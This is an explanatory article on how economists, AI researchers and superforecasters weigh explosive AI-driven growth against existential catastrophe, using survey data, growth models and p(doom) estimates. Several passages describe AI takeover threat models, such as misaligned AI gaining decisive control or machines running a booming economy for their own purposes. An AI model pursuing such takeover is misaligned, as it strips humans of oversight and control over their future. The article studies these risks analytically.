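# Radical prosperity and catastrophe from advanced AI: how forecasters weigh the two

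## What is being weighed, and why is one average not enough?

Many people who forecast the effects of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) give a non-negligible probability both to a future in which living standards rise faster than ever before and to one in which AI kills everyone or permanently ends human control over the future. Economists, AI researchers, professional forecasters and company heads have all put numbers on these outcomes, but they use different evidence and often mean different things by the same words.

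A hypothetical technology has a 90% chance of multiplying everyone's consumption by ten and a 10% chance of killing everyone. Average consumption rises ninefold, since 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The average is the same for a 50% chance of eighteenfold consumption and a 50% chance of extinction, or for a 9% chance of hundredfold consumption and a 91% chance of extinction. Hardly anyone would be indifferent between these three gambles, or between any of them and a safe ninefold rise. The average is useless for deciding whether to go ahead because it counts extinction as merely a year of zero consumption.

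To decide, people must estimate how likely each outcome is, which is hard for a technology that nobody has built yet. They must also judge how the outcomes depend on each other. One chance falls as the other rises in the invented case, but both might rise together with real AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calls the two possibilities "correlated", since AI that could transform living standards is also the AI most likely to threaten human survival. Finally, people must value the outcomes on a single scale, and those who agree on every probability can still disagree about these values. Jones, an economist at Stanford, worries that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person, as he explains in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

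### The outcomes

Transformative AI is AI that could do nearly all economically valuable work and so change the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, defined the term in 2016 by the size of the change alone. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser wrote that most readers pictured something far too small. His charts of six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history show a much larger change after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

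Other writers define transformative AI differently. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) applies the term once unaided machines can perform every economically valuable task better than humans. The researcher Ajeya Cotra used it for AI that drives world output to grow by 20 to 30% a year, as *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) notes. Cotra's definition guarantees such growth once transformative AI arrives, whereas under Growiec and Prettner's it might not follow, since governments might forbid machines from doing all the work or energy might run short. Some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) also include an economic outcome. The term usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, but METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, lists definitions based on $100 billion in profits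 or 10% world growth.

Radical prosperity means living standards rising many times faster than in modern history. Income per person in the United States has grown about 2% a year, which Jones estimates has raised it roughly 18-fold since 1870. At 10% a year, the same rise would take about 30 years.

Explosive growth means that world output grows about ten times faster than it does today, or roughly 20 to 30% a year or more. Davidson uses 30%, at which the world economy would double every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. At that pace, the electrification of Britain and the United States, which took from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, also require output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a quick recovery from a war that halved the economy would not count. Explosive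 growth does not measure how well people live. World output is population times average income, and the average can rise sharply while most incomes stay the same. Davidson notes that explosive growth would not necessarily be a good outcome.

The standard definition of catastrophe comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) describes an existential risk as one that could bring the intelligent life that began on Earth to a premature end, or permanently ruin most of its chances of a good future. An existential catastrophe is such a risk come true. The definition specifies a "premature" end because the universe will eventually become uninhabitable whatever anyone does. Extinction as such therefore cannot be the catastrophe, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

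Extinction is also only one of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk. Humanity might survive but never reach technological maturity, by which he means productivity and control over nature close to the possible maximum. It might reach maturity in a dismally flawed form that nobody can repair, or reach it in good shape and ruin its prospects later. In the last two cases the economy has already boomed, so the same history can contain both radical prosperity and existential catastrophe. A forecaster who gives 60% to prosperity and 50% to catastrophe is therefore not necessarily mistaken.

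People in the field use "p(doom)" for their own estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists human extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation among the events people mean by "doom", and notes that there is no standard method for estimating the probability. These different meanings can cause serious misunderstandings, as in an exchange in the LessWrong discussion of *Stop talking about p doom*. Bob gives 5% and thinks the risk is worth taking. He means extinction, and privately thinks humans are 95% likely to lose power, which he accepts. Alice takes him to mean that disempowerment is 5% likely. Dates cause similar confusion. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the same piece, commenters contrast older estimates that ran to 2100 with newer talk of ten years or less.

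Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what is good for people. Growiec and Prettner warn against confusing this with how the word is commonly used for today's chatbots, which is training a model to give fewer unwanted answers. AI takeover is a state in which AI systems make the decisive choices and humans can no longer reverse them. The systems need not be hostile or conscious. For example, firms and governments might hand over decisions one at a time because competitors that had already done so were faster and cheaper.

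Definitions of catastrophe differ on whether an AI takeover counts as one. Many people count any permanent loss of control over the future as an existential catastrophe, but Growiec and Prettner do not. In their best scenario, which they call cornucopia, a well-aligned AI takes over and looks after people indefinitely. Two forecasters could therefore expect exactly the same future and disagree about whether it is a catastrophe.

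### Conditions and years

A conditional probability is the chance that one thing happens if another does, while an unconditional probability doesn't depend on that assumption. In 2021, Davidson gave a probability of more than 30% to human-level AI arriving early enough for explosive growth by 2100, and more than a third to explosive growth if it did. Multiplying the two gives an unconditional probability of at least 10% for explosive growth by 2100 (0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1).

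News about whether powerful AI will arrive changes the probability of every outcome that depends on it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to a boom, 10% to a catastrophe and 50% to powerful AI, and thinks neither outcome can happen without powerful AI. If powerful AI arrives, she should double both probabilities, to 80% and 20%. She would then be both more hopeful and more frightened, without contradiction.

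It is easy to quote a forecast and leave out its conditions. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled a world of fully autonomous AI and found annual growth 3.8 percentage points higher on average than in a world where AI only assists people. Its analysts assumed that the autonomous AI was safe, aligned and successfully deployed, and they called the result an upper bound. Anyone who quotes the gain as an unconditional forecast is treating alignment as certain to work.

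Growiec and Prettner string four such conditions together. They write p₁ for the chance that transformative AI arrives within some period, p₂ for the chance of a takeover if it does, p₃ for the chance that the AI in charge is misaligned, and p₄ for the chance that an AI which starts out aligned cannot correct its goals when circumstances change. Doom can come by either of the last two routes:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

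With all four probabilities at 0.5, this comes to about 19%. Given that transformative AI has arrived (p₁ = 1), it is about 38%, so a person could honestly report either figure without changing their beliefs.

The formula also shows that nearly the same p(doom) can go with a tenfold difference in the chance of cornucopia. With all four probabilities at 0.5, the chance of cornucopia is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. In another of the paper's illustrations, transformative AI is certain, takeover has a probability of 0.8, and each of the two kinds of alignment failure has a probability of 0.1. The chance of doom is then 15%, close to the earlier figure, but the chance of cornucopia is 65%. These values are only illustrative, and Growiec and Prettner know of no attempt to elicit the four probabilities from experts. Their tree also assumes that a growth explosion requires a takeover, which is disputable.

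The hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Jones tries a rate of 1% a year, which he calls "completely made up". Over 40 years, that rate gives humanity about a 67% chance of survival (e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 0.67). The one-off 10% risk in the opening example equals a hazard of only about 0.26% a year over the same period. A constant hazard, however small, eventually makes extinction certain, and at 1% a year the expected wait is 100 years. A forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the forecaster treats the danger as temporary or as a permanent feature of living with AI.

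The discount rate, written ρ, is the yearly rate at which future welfare counts for less than present welfare. At 1% a year, welfare 40 years away gets a weight of e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 0.67. Small changes in ρ have large effects. An endless future at today's level of welfare is worth 1/ρ years of the present, which is 100 years at 1% and 50 years at 2%. The hazard rate uses the same formula, but it is a belief about whether anyone will be alive, while the discount rate is a judgement about how much their welfare should count in a choice made now. No discovery about AI could therefore settle which discount rate is right. The two weights multiply, so with both rates at 1%, welfare 40 years away gets a weight of about 0.45.

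### The forecasters

Academic economists have practice explaining and projecting growth, mostly in economies that grow by a few per cent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu take explosive growth seriously, but concede that predicting it means using growth models outside the range where anyone has tested them against data. Few economists have a professional reason to study how a machine might come to pursue the wrong goal.

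AI researchers know what current methods can do and have a sense of what will work next, while AI safety researchers study how such systems could go wrong. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same things along the way, such as their own survival. Only 2% were as unfamiliar with logistic regression, a staple of machine learning. The safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about the technical side of machine learning. The sample is limited, since only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied and most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship in Cambridge. Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about safety concepts. Knowing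 less may be why they worry less, but people who are already worried also have more reason to learn about safety.

Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions. They have practice weighing scattered evidence and being scored on the result. Nobody has such a record for extinction, and a wrong prediction of survival could never be scored because no one would be alive to score it.

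Investors have the same problem. They are practised at pricing company earnings and ordinary risks over a span of years, which covers a growth boom but not extinction. Bostrom wrote in *Existential risks* (2002) that "only a fool would bet on human extinction", because the winner could never collect.

The heads of AI companies see unreleased systems before almost anyone else, and they get daily practice at judging what the next model will do and what customers will pay for it. They also use their predictions to raise money.

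### Four broad expectations

Some forecasters think radical prosperity and catastrophe are both unlikely. They expect AI to be another useful technology, with a small to moderate effect on growth and no threat to human survival. Growiec and Prettner call this scenario "more of the same" and place the economists Daron Acemoglu and William Nordhaus near it.

Others expect mostly gains, with machines doing most of the work, incomes rising sharply and the dangers proving manageable. This view is consistent with a cluster of beliefs that Field found among his respondents, that AI is a tool without goals of its own and that people can always switch it off.

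A third camp expects mostly catastrophe. According to a critic's summary in *Against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that building superintelligent AI is almost guaranteed to kill everyone, whoever builds it, and that only a global ban would therefore help.

Some people give large chances to both prosperity and catastrophe, usually because they think the abilities that would make AI so valuable would also make it dangerous. According to SIEPR, Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, told a conference in 2015 that AI would probably "sort of lead to the end of the world", and that there would be great companies in the meantime.

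## How much economic growth do forecasters expect from AI?

Most forecasters expect AI to make the United States economy grow only a little faster than officially projected. Even if AI outperforms people at most kinds of work by 2030, they expect growth of about 3 to 5% a year. A smaller group of researchers thinks such AI could push growth to 30% a year or more. Over 25 years, an economy growing at 3.5% a year becomes 2.4 times as large, while one growing at 30% becomes about 700 times as large.

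*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, collected between October 2025 and February 2026. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies and the rest at American think tanks and research institutes. Answering the questions took eight hours on average, and the experts received $100 an hour.

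The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and about one in forty were in the final sample. They aimed for 50 well-known economists, such as Nobel Prize winners, but recruited two. The economists who took part were also younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to the under-represented groups to correct for this.

### Three speeds of AI progress

Respondents read descriptions of three states that AI might have reached by the end of 2030.

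In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.

In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job of up to five days, and largely automated laboratories make rapid progress on technologies such as solar cells. Self-driving taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.

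In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, and automated researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months. AI can manage a company as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots do household chores faster than most people and can perform the full range of factory tasks.

Karger and colleagues count an ability as achieved only if AI is as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than that person's salary. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and respondents had to judge how quickly firms would adopt it.

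On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13% and the public gave it 18%. AI experts were only slightly more optimistic than economists about progress overall. They gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62%, compared with the economists' 61%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey. Economists disagreed considerably among themselves, and a quarter gave the rapid scenario 20% or more.

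### The growth forecasts

Respondents forecast the average yearly growth of US output, after inflation, for 2025 to 2029 and for 2045 to 2049, both unconditionally and under each scenario. The table shows each group's median forecast. The ranges run from the group's median 10th percentile to its median 90th percentile. Each respondent sees a 10% chance that growth will fall below their 10th percentile and a 10% chance that it will exceed their 90th.

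| Group | Unconditional, 2025–29 | Unconditional, 2045–49 | Rapid scenario, 2025–29 | Rapid scenario, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0%) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% (2.3 to 9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% (1.0 to 7.0%) |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% (2.5 to 7.1%) |

The unconditional forecast of 2.5% growth is modest but still above most official and private forecasts. Eight of the nine forecasts that Karger and colleagues looked at put growth in the late 2020s at 1.9 to 2.1%, and the two that extend to the late 2040s put it at 1.3% and 1.6%.

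The rapid-scenario forecasts for 2025 to 2029 are less surprising than they look, because the scenario describes AI in 2030, a year after that period ends. The later period is a better test of how much growth economists expect from such AI, since by 2045 firms would have had about 15 years to put it to use. The median economist still expects only 3.5% a year (4.0% without the reweighting). The American economy grew faster than that from 1951 to 1973, at about 4.1% a year, though its population was also growing faster then.

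In their written reasons, economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption. Electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to noticeably raise productivity. Some economists pointed to ageing populations, trade wars and climate change, or to the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Others, the Forecasting Research Institute reports, noted that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

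Faster growth may not make the typical family much richer. In the rapid scenario, AI experts expect more growth than economists do, but they forecast a real median household income of $95,000 in 2050, compared with the economists' $100,000. Median income was about $80,600 in 2023, so even the economists expect it to rise only 24% over 27 years. The AI experts also expect workers' share of output to fall from about 55% in 2025 to 40%, which would help explain why most families gain so little from the faster growth.

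### Where catastrophe would appear in these numbers

Karger and colleagues told respondents who thought the growth question might become invalid, for example because human economic activity had ceased, to enter −100% for the percentile concerned. The 10th percentile should drop to −100% only if the respondent puts the chance of this above 10%, and the median only if it is above 50%. A respondent who gave extinction a 5% chance could still enter ordinary growth rates at all three percentiles.

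The median can hide a very divided forecast. Suppose someone gives a 45% chance to extinction, a 45% chance to 30% growth and a 10% chance to ordinary growth of 3%. Her median is 3%, the same as that of a colleague who expects nothing unusual to happen. The outer percentiles would show the difference between them, but few of the survey's headline figures use those percentiles.

Those outer percentiles put a rough upper limit on how worried the respondents were. In the rapid scenario, the median 10th percentile for the late 2040s is 1.0% among economists and 2.3% among AI experts. At least half of each group therefore gave no more than a 10% chance to growth below those rates, including the case in which human economic activity ends. The limit is less informative about AI takeover, because a respondent might reasonably have entered a high growth rate for a future in which machines ran a booming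 economy for their own purposes. Some respondents may also have missed the instruction, which was among the details of the question.

Two features of the analysis also play down extreme views. The researchers asked experts whose median growth forecasts fell outside a range of −2% to 30% to check for mistakes, although nobody had to change a forecast. When the researchers combined everyone's forecasts into a single distribution, they treated growth above 10% as 10% to keep a few outliers from dominating the spread.

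### Other economists and the heads of AI companies

In October 2026, the Financial Times published a survey of 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States. Búsqueda ran the article in Spanish as *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA*. Of the economists surveyed, 54% expected significant gains in output and productivity in many or almost all G20 countries over the next decade. Most expected no large or lasting rise in unemployment, but 32 warned that African countries with weak infrastructure could fall behind.

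The article gives no growth rate for "significant". The World Bank expects productivity worldwide to grow by only about 0.8% a year this decade without a major technological change, down from 1.4% in the 2000s. Compared with that, an extra half a percentage point would be significant, so these economists could easily agree with the cautious forecasts above. Luis Garicano, a professor at the London School of Economics, was less hopeful about Europe, where he expects regulation to hold back adoption.

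The Clark Center, which regularly polls leading economists, asked whether AI would substantially raise the growth of income per person in the United States and Western Europe over ten years. In its *AI and Growth* poll, 46% of the American panel agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed, with answers weighted by confidence. Nearly half the panel was uncertain even though "substantial" is a vague term that doesn't commit them to a particular growth rate.

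Heads of AI companies expect more upheaval. Karger and colleagues cite Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20% within five years, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who predicted that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear while the world grew richer than ever. Typical unemployment forecasts in the survey were lower than Amodei's, even under the rapid scenario, in which the AI experts expected 8% in 2050 and the economists expected 6%. Neither Amodei's prediction nor Altman's is a growth forecast. Unemployment of 20% could accompany a boom in which machines did the work, or an ordinary deep recession.

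### Why some models predict explosive growth

World economic growth has sped up more than tenfold before. According to The Economist's *What if AI made the world’s economic growth explode?* (2025), world output grew by about 0.1% a year on average until 1700, 0.5% a year from 1700 to 1820, and 2.8% a year in the 20th century.

In his 2021 report, Davidson explained much of this history by a feedback loop in which more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke in the decades around 1900, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI that could replace workers might restart it, because firms can spend their profits on more computers and robots even if the population doesn't grow.

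Part of the argument works even without new ideas. Today a country can build machines much faster than it can raise workers. Each new machine has fewer people to run it, so it adds less than the one before. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, the economy could double both its machines and its labour force, and output would double too. Growth would then settle near the rate at which the economy could build computers and robots. A 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson has this result. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, growth rises from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computing capacity improves, which Hanson put at 40%.

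Erdil and Besiroglu work through a version with this equation for output:

Y = A L^α K^(1−α)

Y is output, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and tools, and L is the number of workers, human or digital. A stands for the level of technology, which the model holds fixed. The exponent α, set at 0.7, measures how much output depends on labour. In a standard model only K can grow through investment, but here investment adds to L as well. Using figures for the American economy, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth exceeds 30% a year if

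c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of a digital worker and s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. To estimate c, they take a rough figure for the computation done by a human brain, 10^15 operations a second, and price it at what computer hardware cost when they wrote, in 2023. That comes to about $15,000. The condition then holds if the economy saves at least 20% of its output, which Western countries have done in the past.

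The result depends heavily on the $15,000 cost of a digital worker. If depreciation is small enough to ignore, growth in this model is proportional to c^(−0.7), so a digital worker costing $150,000 would give growth of about 6% a year at the same saving rate. The $15,000 figure assumes that AI software will use computation as efficiently as the brain does, and no one knows whether it will. But the calculation may also understate growth, because it keeps hardware prices fixed, although they have been falling for decades, and treats each digital worker as no more productive than an average American worker.

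If AI also takes over research, growth could keep accelerating. If 1% more capital of every kind, now including digital workers, raises output by β%, and 1% more research eventually raises the level of technology by r%, then investment increases output both directly and through better technology. When β + r is greater than 1, doubling all investment more than doubles output, which leaves more to invest in the next round, so the growth rate itself rises. Even though ideas get harder to find, one estimate for the United States puts r at about 0.32, so β would only need to exceed 0.68. Many economists would expect β to be close to 1, since duplicating every factory and worker should double output. No economy can accelerate without limit, so the model must fail at some point, but it gives no indication of when.

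Erdil and Besiroglu also consider a temporary surge in growth. If AI took over a large share of work within a few years, output would rise to a much higher level, and growth would be explosive during that rise, whatever happened afterwards.

More recent models also predict rapid growth. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 model by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AGI arrives, and wages collapse unless governments redistribute the gains.

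Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at "about even". Karger and colleagues quote this figure as though it applied only if AI that can broadly replace workers is developed, which would make the forecast less bold.

### The bottleneck objection

The most common objection is that slow progress in essential parts of the economy limits overall growth. If AI makes some products almost free, people will spend more of their money on whatever still takes human time, so the parts of the economy that have improved least will come to dominate it. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why health care keeps getting more expensive while computers get cheaper. Aghion and colleagues showed in 2018 that this effect can keep growth slow even in an economy that has automated nearly everything.

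In an extreme version, an economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. AI does 95% of the work at no cost, and people still have to do the other 5%. Everyone can move into the remaining jobs, so output can rise at most twentyfold. After that, growth depends on how fast people get better at those tasks.

A twentyfold rise is still enormous. It means growth of about 16% a year over 20 years, or about 3% a year over a century. A bottleneck therefore doesn't rule out a boom by itself. The size of the boom depends on how much work resists automation and how easily people can do without that work, and its speed depends on how quickly AI takes over the rest.

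Erdil and Besiroglu complain that critics rarely supply such numbers. Pointing out that land, energy and raw materials are limited doesn't show that these limits would hold growth to 3% rather than 30%. They also think that people who expect customers to insist on human-made goods and services may underestimate what AI could do if it could replace workers at nearly any task. They find regulation a stronger objection. It could prevent explosive growth, but governments would have to coordinate worldwide and for a long time, while the technology got cheaper and countries had more to gain by dropping the restrictions. People could also slow growth by insisting on approving every important decision.

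Sceptics reasonably reply that the models predict explosive growth because they assume AI can do everything important that people do, whereas every technology so far has left much of that work to people. Power stations and factories also take years to build, and it is unclear how much even very capable AI could shorten that. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against high confidence in their own odds.

### Acemoglu's task-by-task estimate

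Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, starts from the tasks that AI can already help with. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital), or about 0.7% over ten years. According to a summary by Karger and colleagues, most of the tasks that AI can affect are worth little, or AI cannot yet do them reliably, or both.

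In this kind of estimate, the gain in productivity is roughly the share of the economy's costs spent on the affected tasks times the average saving on those tasks. If AI cut costs by 15% on tasks that made up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.75%. These numbers are invented, but the result is close to Acemoglu's total for a decade. AI would have to produce large savings on many tasks to raise productivity much across the whole economy.

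The result is very sensitive to the numbers being multiplied. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also worked from estimates of which tasks AI could perform, but they assumed different rates of adoption and different shares of tasks worth automating. They got gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, at least seven times Acemoglu's figure. But they expect the gains to fade unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

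People who expect explosive growth can accept Acemoglu's arithmetic but reject it as a guide to the long run, because he was estimating the near-term effects of AI that assists with some tasks. His multiplication is also reliable only for small changes, and it leaves out new products and faster research. Acemoglu's defenders can reply that people have expected too much of new technologies before, and that forecasters should start from the tasks AI can demonstrably do. That reply is weaker now than when he made his estimate, because the range of those tasks keeps growing.

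### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

Acemoglu and the growth theorists seem to be assuming different levels of AI capability. In 2025, the economist Tom Cunningham argued that forecasters in general disagree about how capable AI will become but mostly agree about what a given level of capability would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tested this claim with their survey data and reached the opposite conclusion.

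Forecasters can disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is, and about how fast the economy would grow with or without it. In a hypothetical example, forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% or 2.4%. Averaged over both outcomes, A expects growth of 4.4% and B expects about 2.8%. If both gave rapid progress a 25% chance, they would expect 3.5% and 3.3%, so almost all of their disagreement is about how likely rapid progress is.

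Karger and colleagues broke down the spread in economists' growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029, measured as variance, by source. Disagreement about how likely the rapid scenario was accounted for 0.3% of the total, and disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16%. The rest, about 84%, came from each economist's own uncertainty. Among AI experts forecasting the late 2040s, disagreement about growth within a scenario accounted for 31%, and disagreement about the scenarios accounted for only 0.4%.

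These figures probably understate how much the speed of AI progress matters. The scenarios describe AI only at the end of 2030. If two respondents agree about 2030 but one expects AI to improve much faster over the following 15 years, the method counts their disagreement about the late 2040s as economic. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have imagined quite different AI systems. The 10% cap on growth shrinks any disagreement with people who expect explosive growth, and the sample contained few of them. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled everyone's forecasts towards them.

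Results from a separate panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute support Karger and colleagues' side of the argument. In February 2026 its members gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities than the respondents in this survey had, yet their economic forecasts were nearly the same. Even when the survey's respondents were asked to assume that by 2030 AI could run companies and do nearly all factory work, the groups' median growth forecasts for the late 2040s ranged from 3.5 to 5.3% a year, far below 30%.

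## How likely do they think catastrophe is, and do the same people expect both?

In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. AI researchers typically put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of human power at 5% or 10%. People who lead work on AI safety and similar dangers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause at 25%. Differences between the questions explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Many of these people also expect AI to do a lot of good. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 64% gave some chance to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one.

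### Estimates from forecasters and researchers

The superforecasters' figure comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Participants estimated the chances of various disasters, wrote down their reasons and tried to change each other's minds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) lists the median answers on extinction from AI by 2100. The 88 superforecasters gave 0.38%, the AI experts 3%, specialists in nuclear and biological risks 2%, and 15 experts on existential risk in general 4.75%. The expert groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median runs from about 0.5% to 10%. Individual answers varied much more, with the middle 90% ranging from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

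A disaster that left a few thousand survivors would not count as extinction. The tournament's superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a disaster that kills at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and its AI experts gave about 12%. Each estimate is at least four times as high as the same group's estimate for extinction caused by AI.

The tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In late spring 2026, it asked them about an AI-caused disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Bloomberg itself concluded that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that the odds are still worryingly high.

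Grace leads AI Impacts, a project that surveys researchers who publish at the top AI conferences and journals. Its October 2023 survey received the 2,778 responses mentioned above. Each respondent got one of three questions about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The general question was how likely future AI advances were to cause this. The second was how likely this was to result from people being unable to control advanced AI, and the third was the general question limited to the next 100 years.

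The median answer was 10% for the version about losing control and 5% for the other two. This is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it cannot be more likely than the disaster as a whole. Different people answered each version, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, but the wording clearly matters. In the general version, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% in the version about control.

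AI Impacts asked the same questions again in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and the 26% who gave at least 25% pull the mean well above the median.

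The doubling of the median reflects only a small shift in people's answers. People like round numbers, and few choose 7 or 8%, so the median tends to jump from 5 to 10% once more than half of them answer 10% or more. Across the three versions of the question from 2023, about 47% gave such an answer, and that share rose by only about four percentage points in 14 months. The wording of the question made at least as large a difference in 2023.

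The same researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner. In 2023 they estimated a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Portfolio reports that by the end of 2024 they had moved that date to 2042. Even the newer answers are almost two years old and predate the AI incidents of summer 2026.

### Safety leaders and laboratory staff

In February 2026, 59 people who attended the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the study of existential risk, agreed to have their estimates published. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

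The question did not mention AI, so the estimates cover anything that might end human control, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which the respondent thought might not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, on reflection, still had a major influence on it.

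People who think the danger is small have little reason to spend their careers on it, or to attend such a meeting. Critics of the survey also pointed out that the organisers invited people partly for belonging to one circle of like-minded researchers, and that many others who worry about AI, including some of the most pessimistic, belong to different circles. The 25% is therefore a measure of what one influential group believes, and weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

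| Group | Asked in | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, caused by AI | None | 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, caused by AI | None | 10% |
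| Safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% |

Some people at AI companies give high probabilities over much shorter periods. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade was greater than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The summary at the top of the article has "this decade" instead, which would shorten the period from ten years to about four at most.

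The non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Palisade admits that the sample is not representative, because it approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and many of the interviewees work on safety.

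Estimates are much higher when "catastrophe" includes less severe outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts thought that, if nothing much changes, 18 of the 24 each have a more than 10% chance of causing a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030. The examples given of such an outcome were a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. These figures do not belong in the table above, because a bad financial crisis could cost more than $100 billion without threatening anyone's survival.

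### Can the researcher surveys be trusted?

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, news coverage in January 2024 reduced the 2023 survey to the claim that researchers think AI has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity. The survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, and the 5% was the median of a wide range of answers rather than a view that researchers shared.

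A more serious concern is that researchers worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and about 10% in 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered the first question stayed to the end, so the questions about extinction did not drive many people away.

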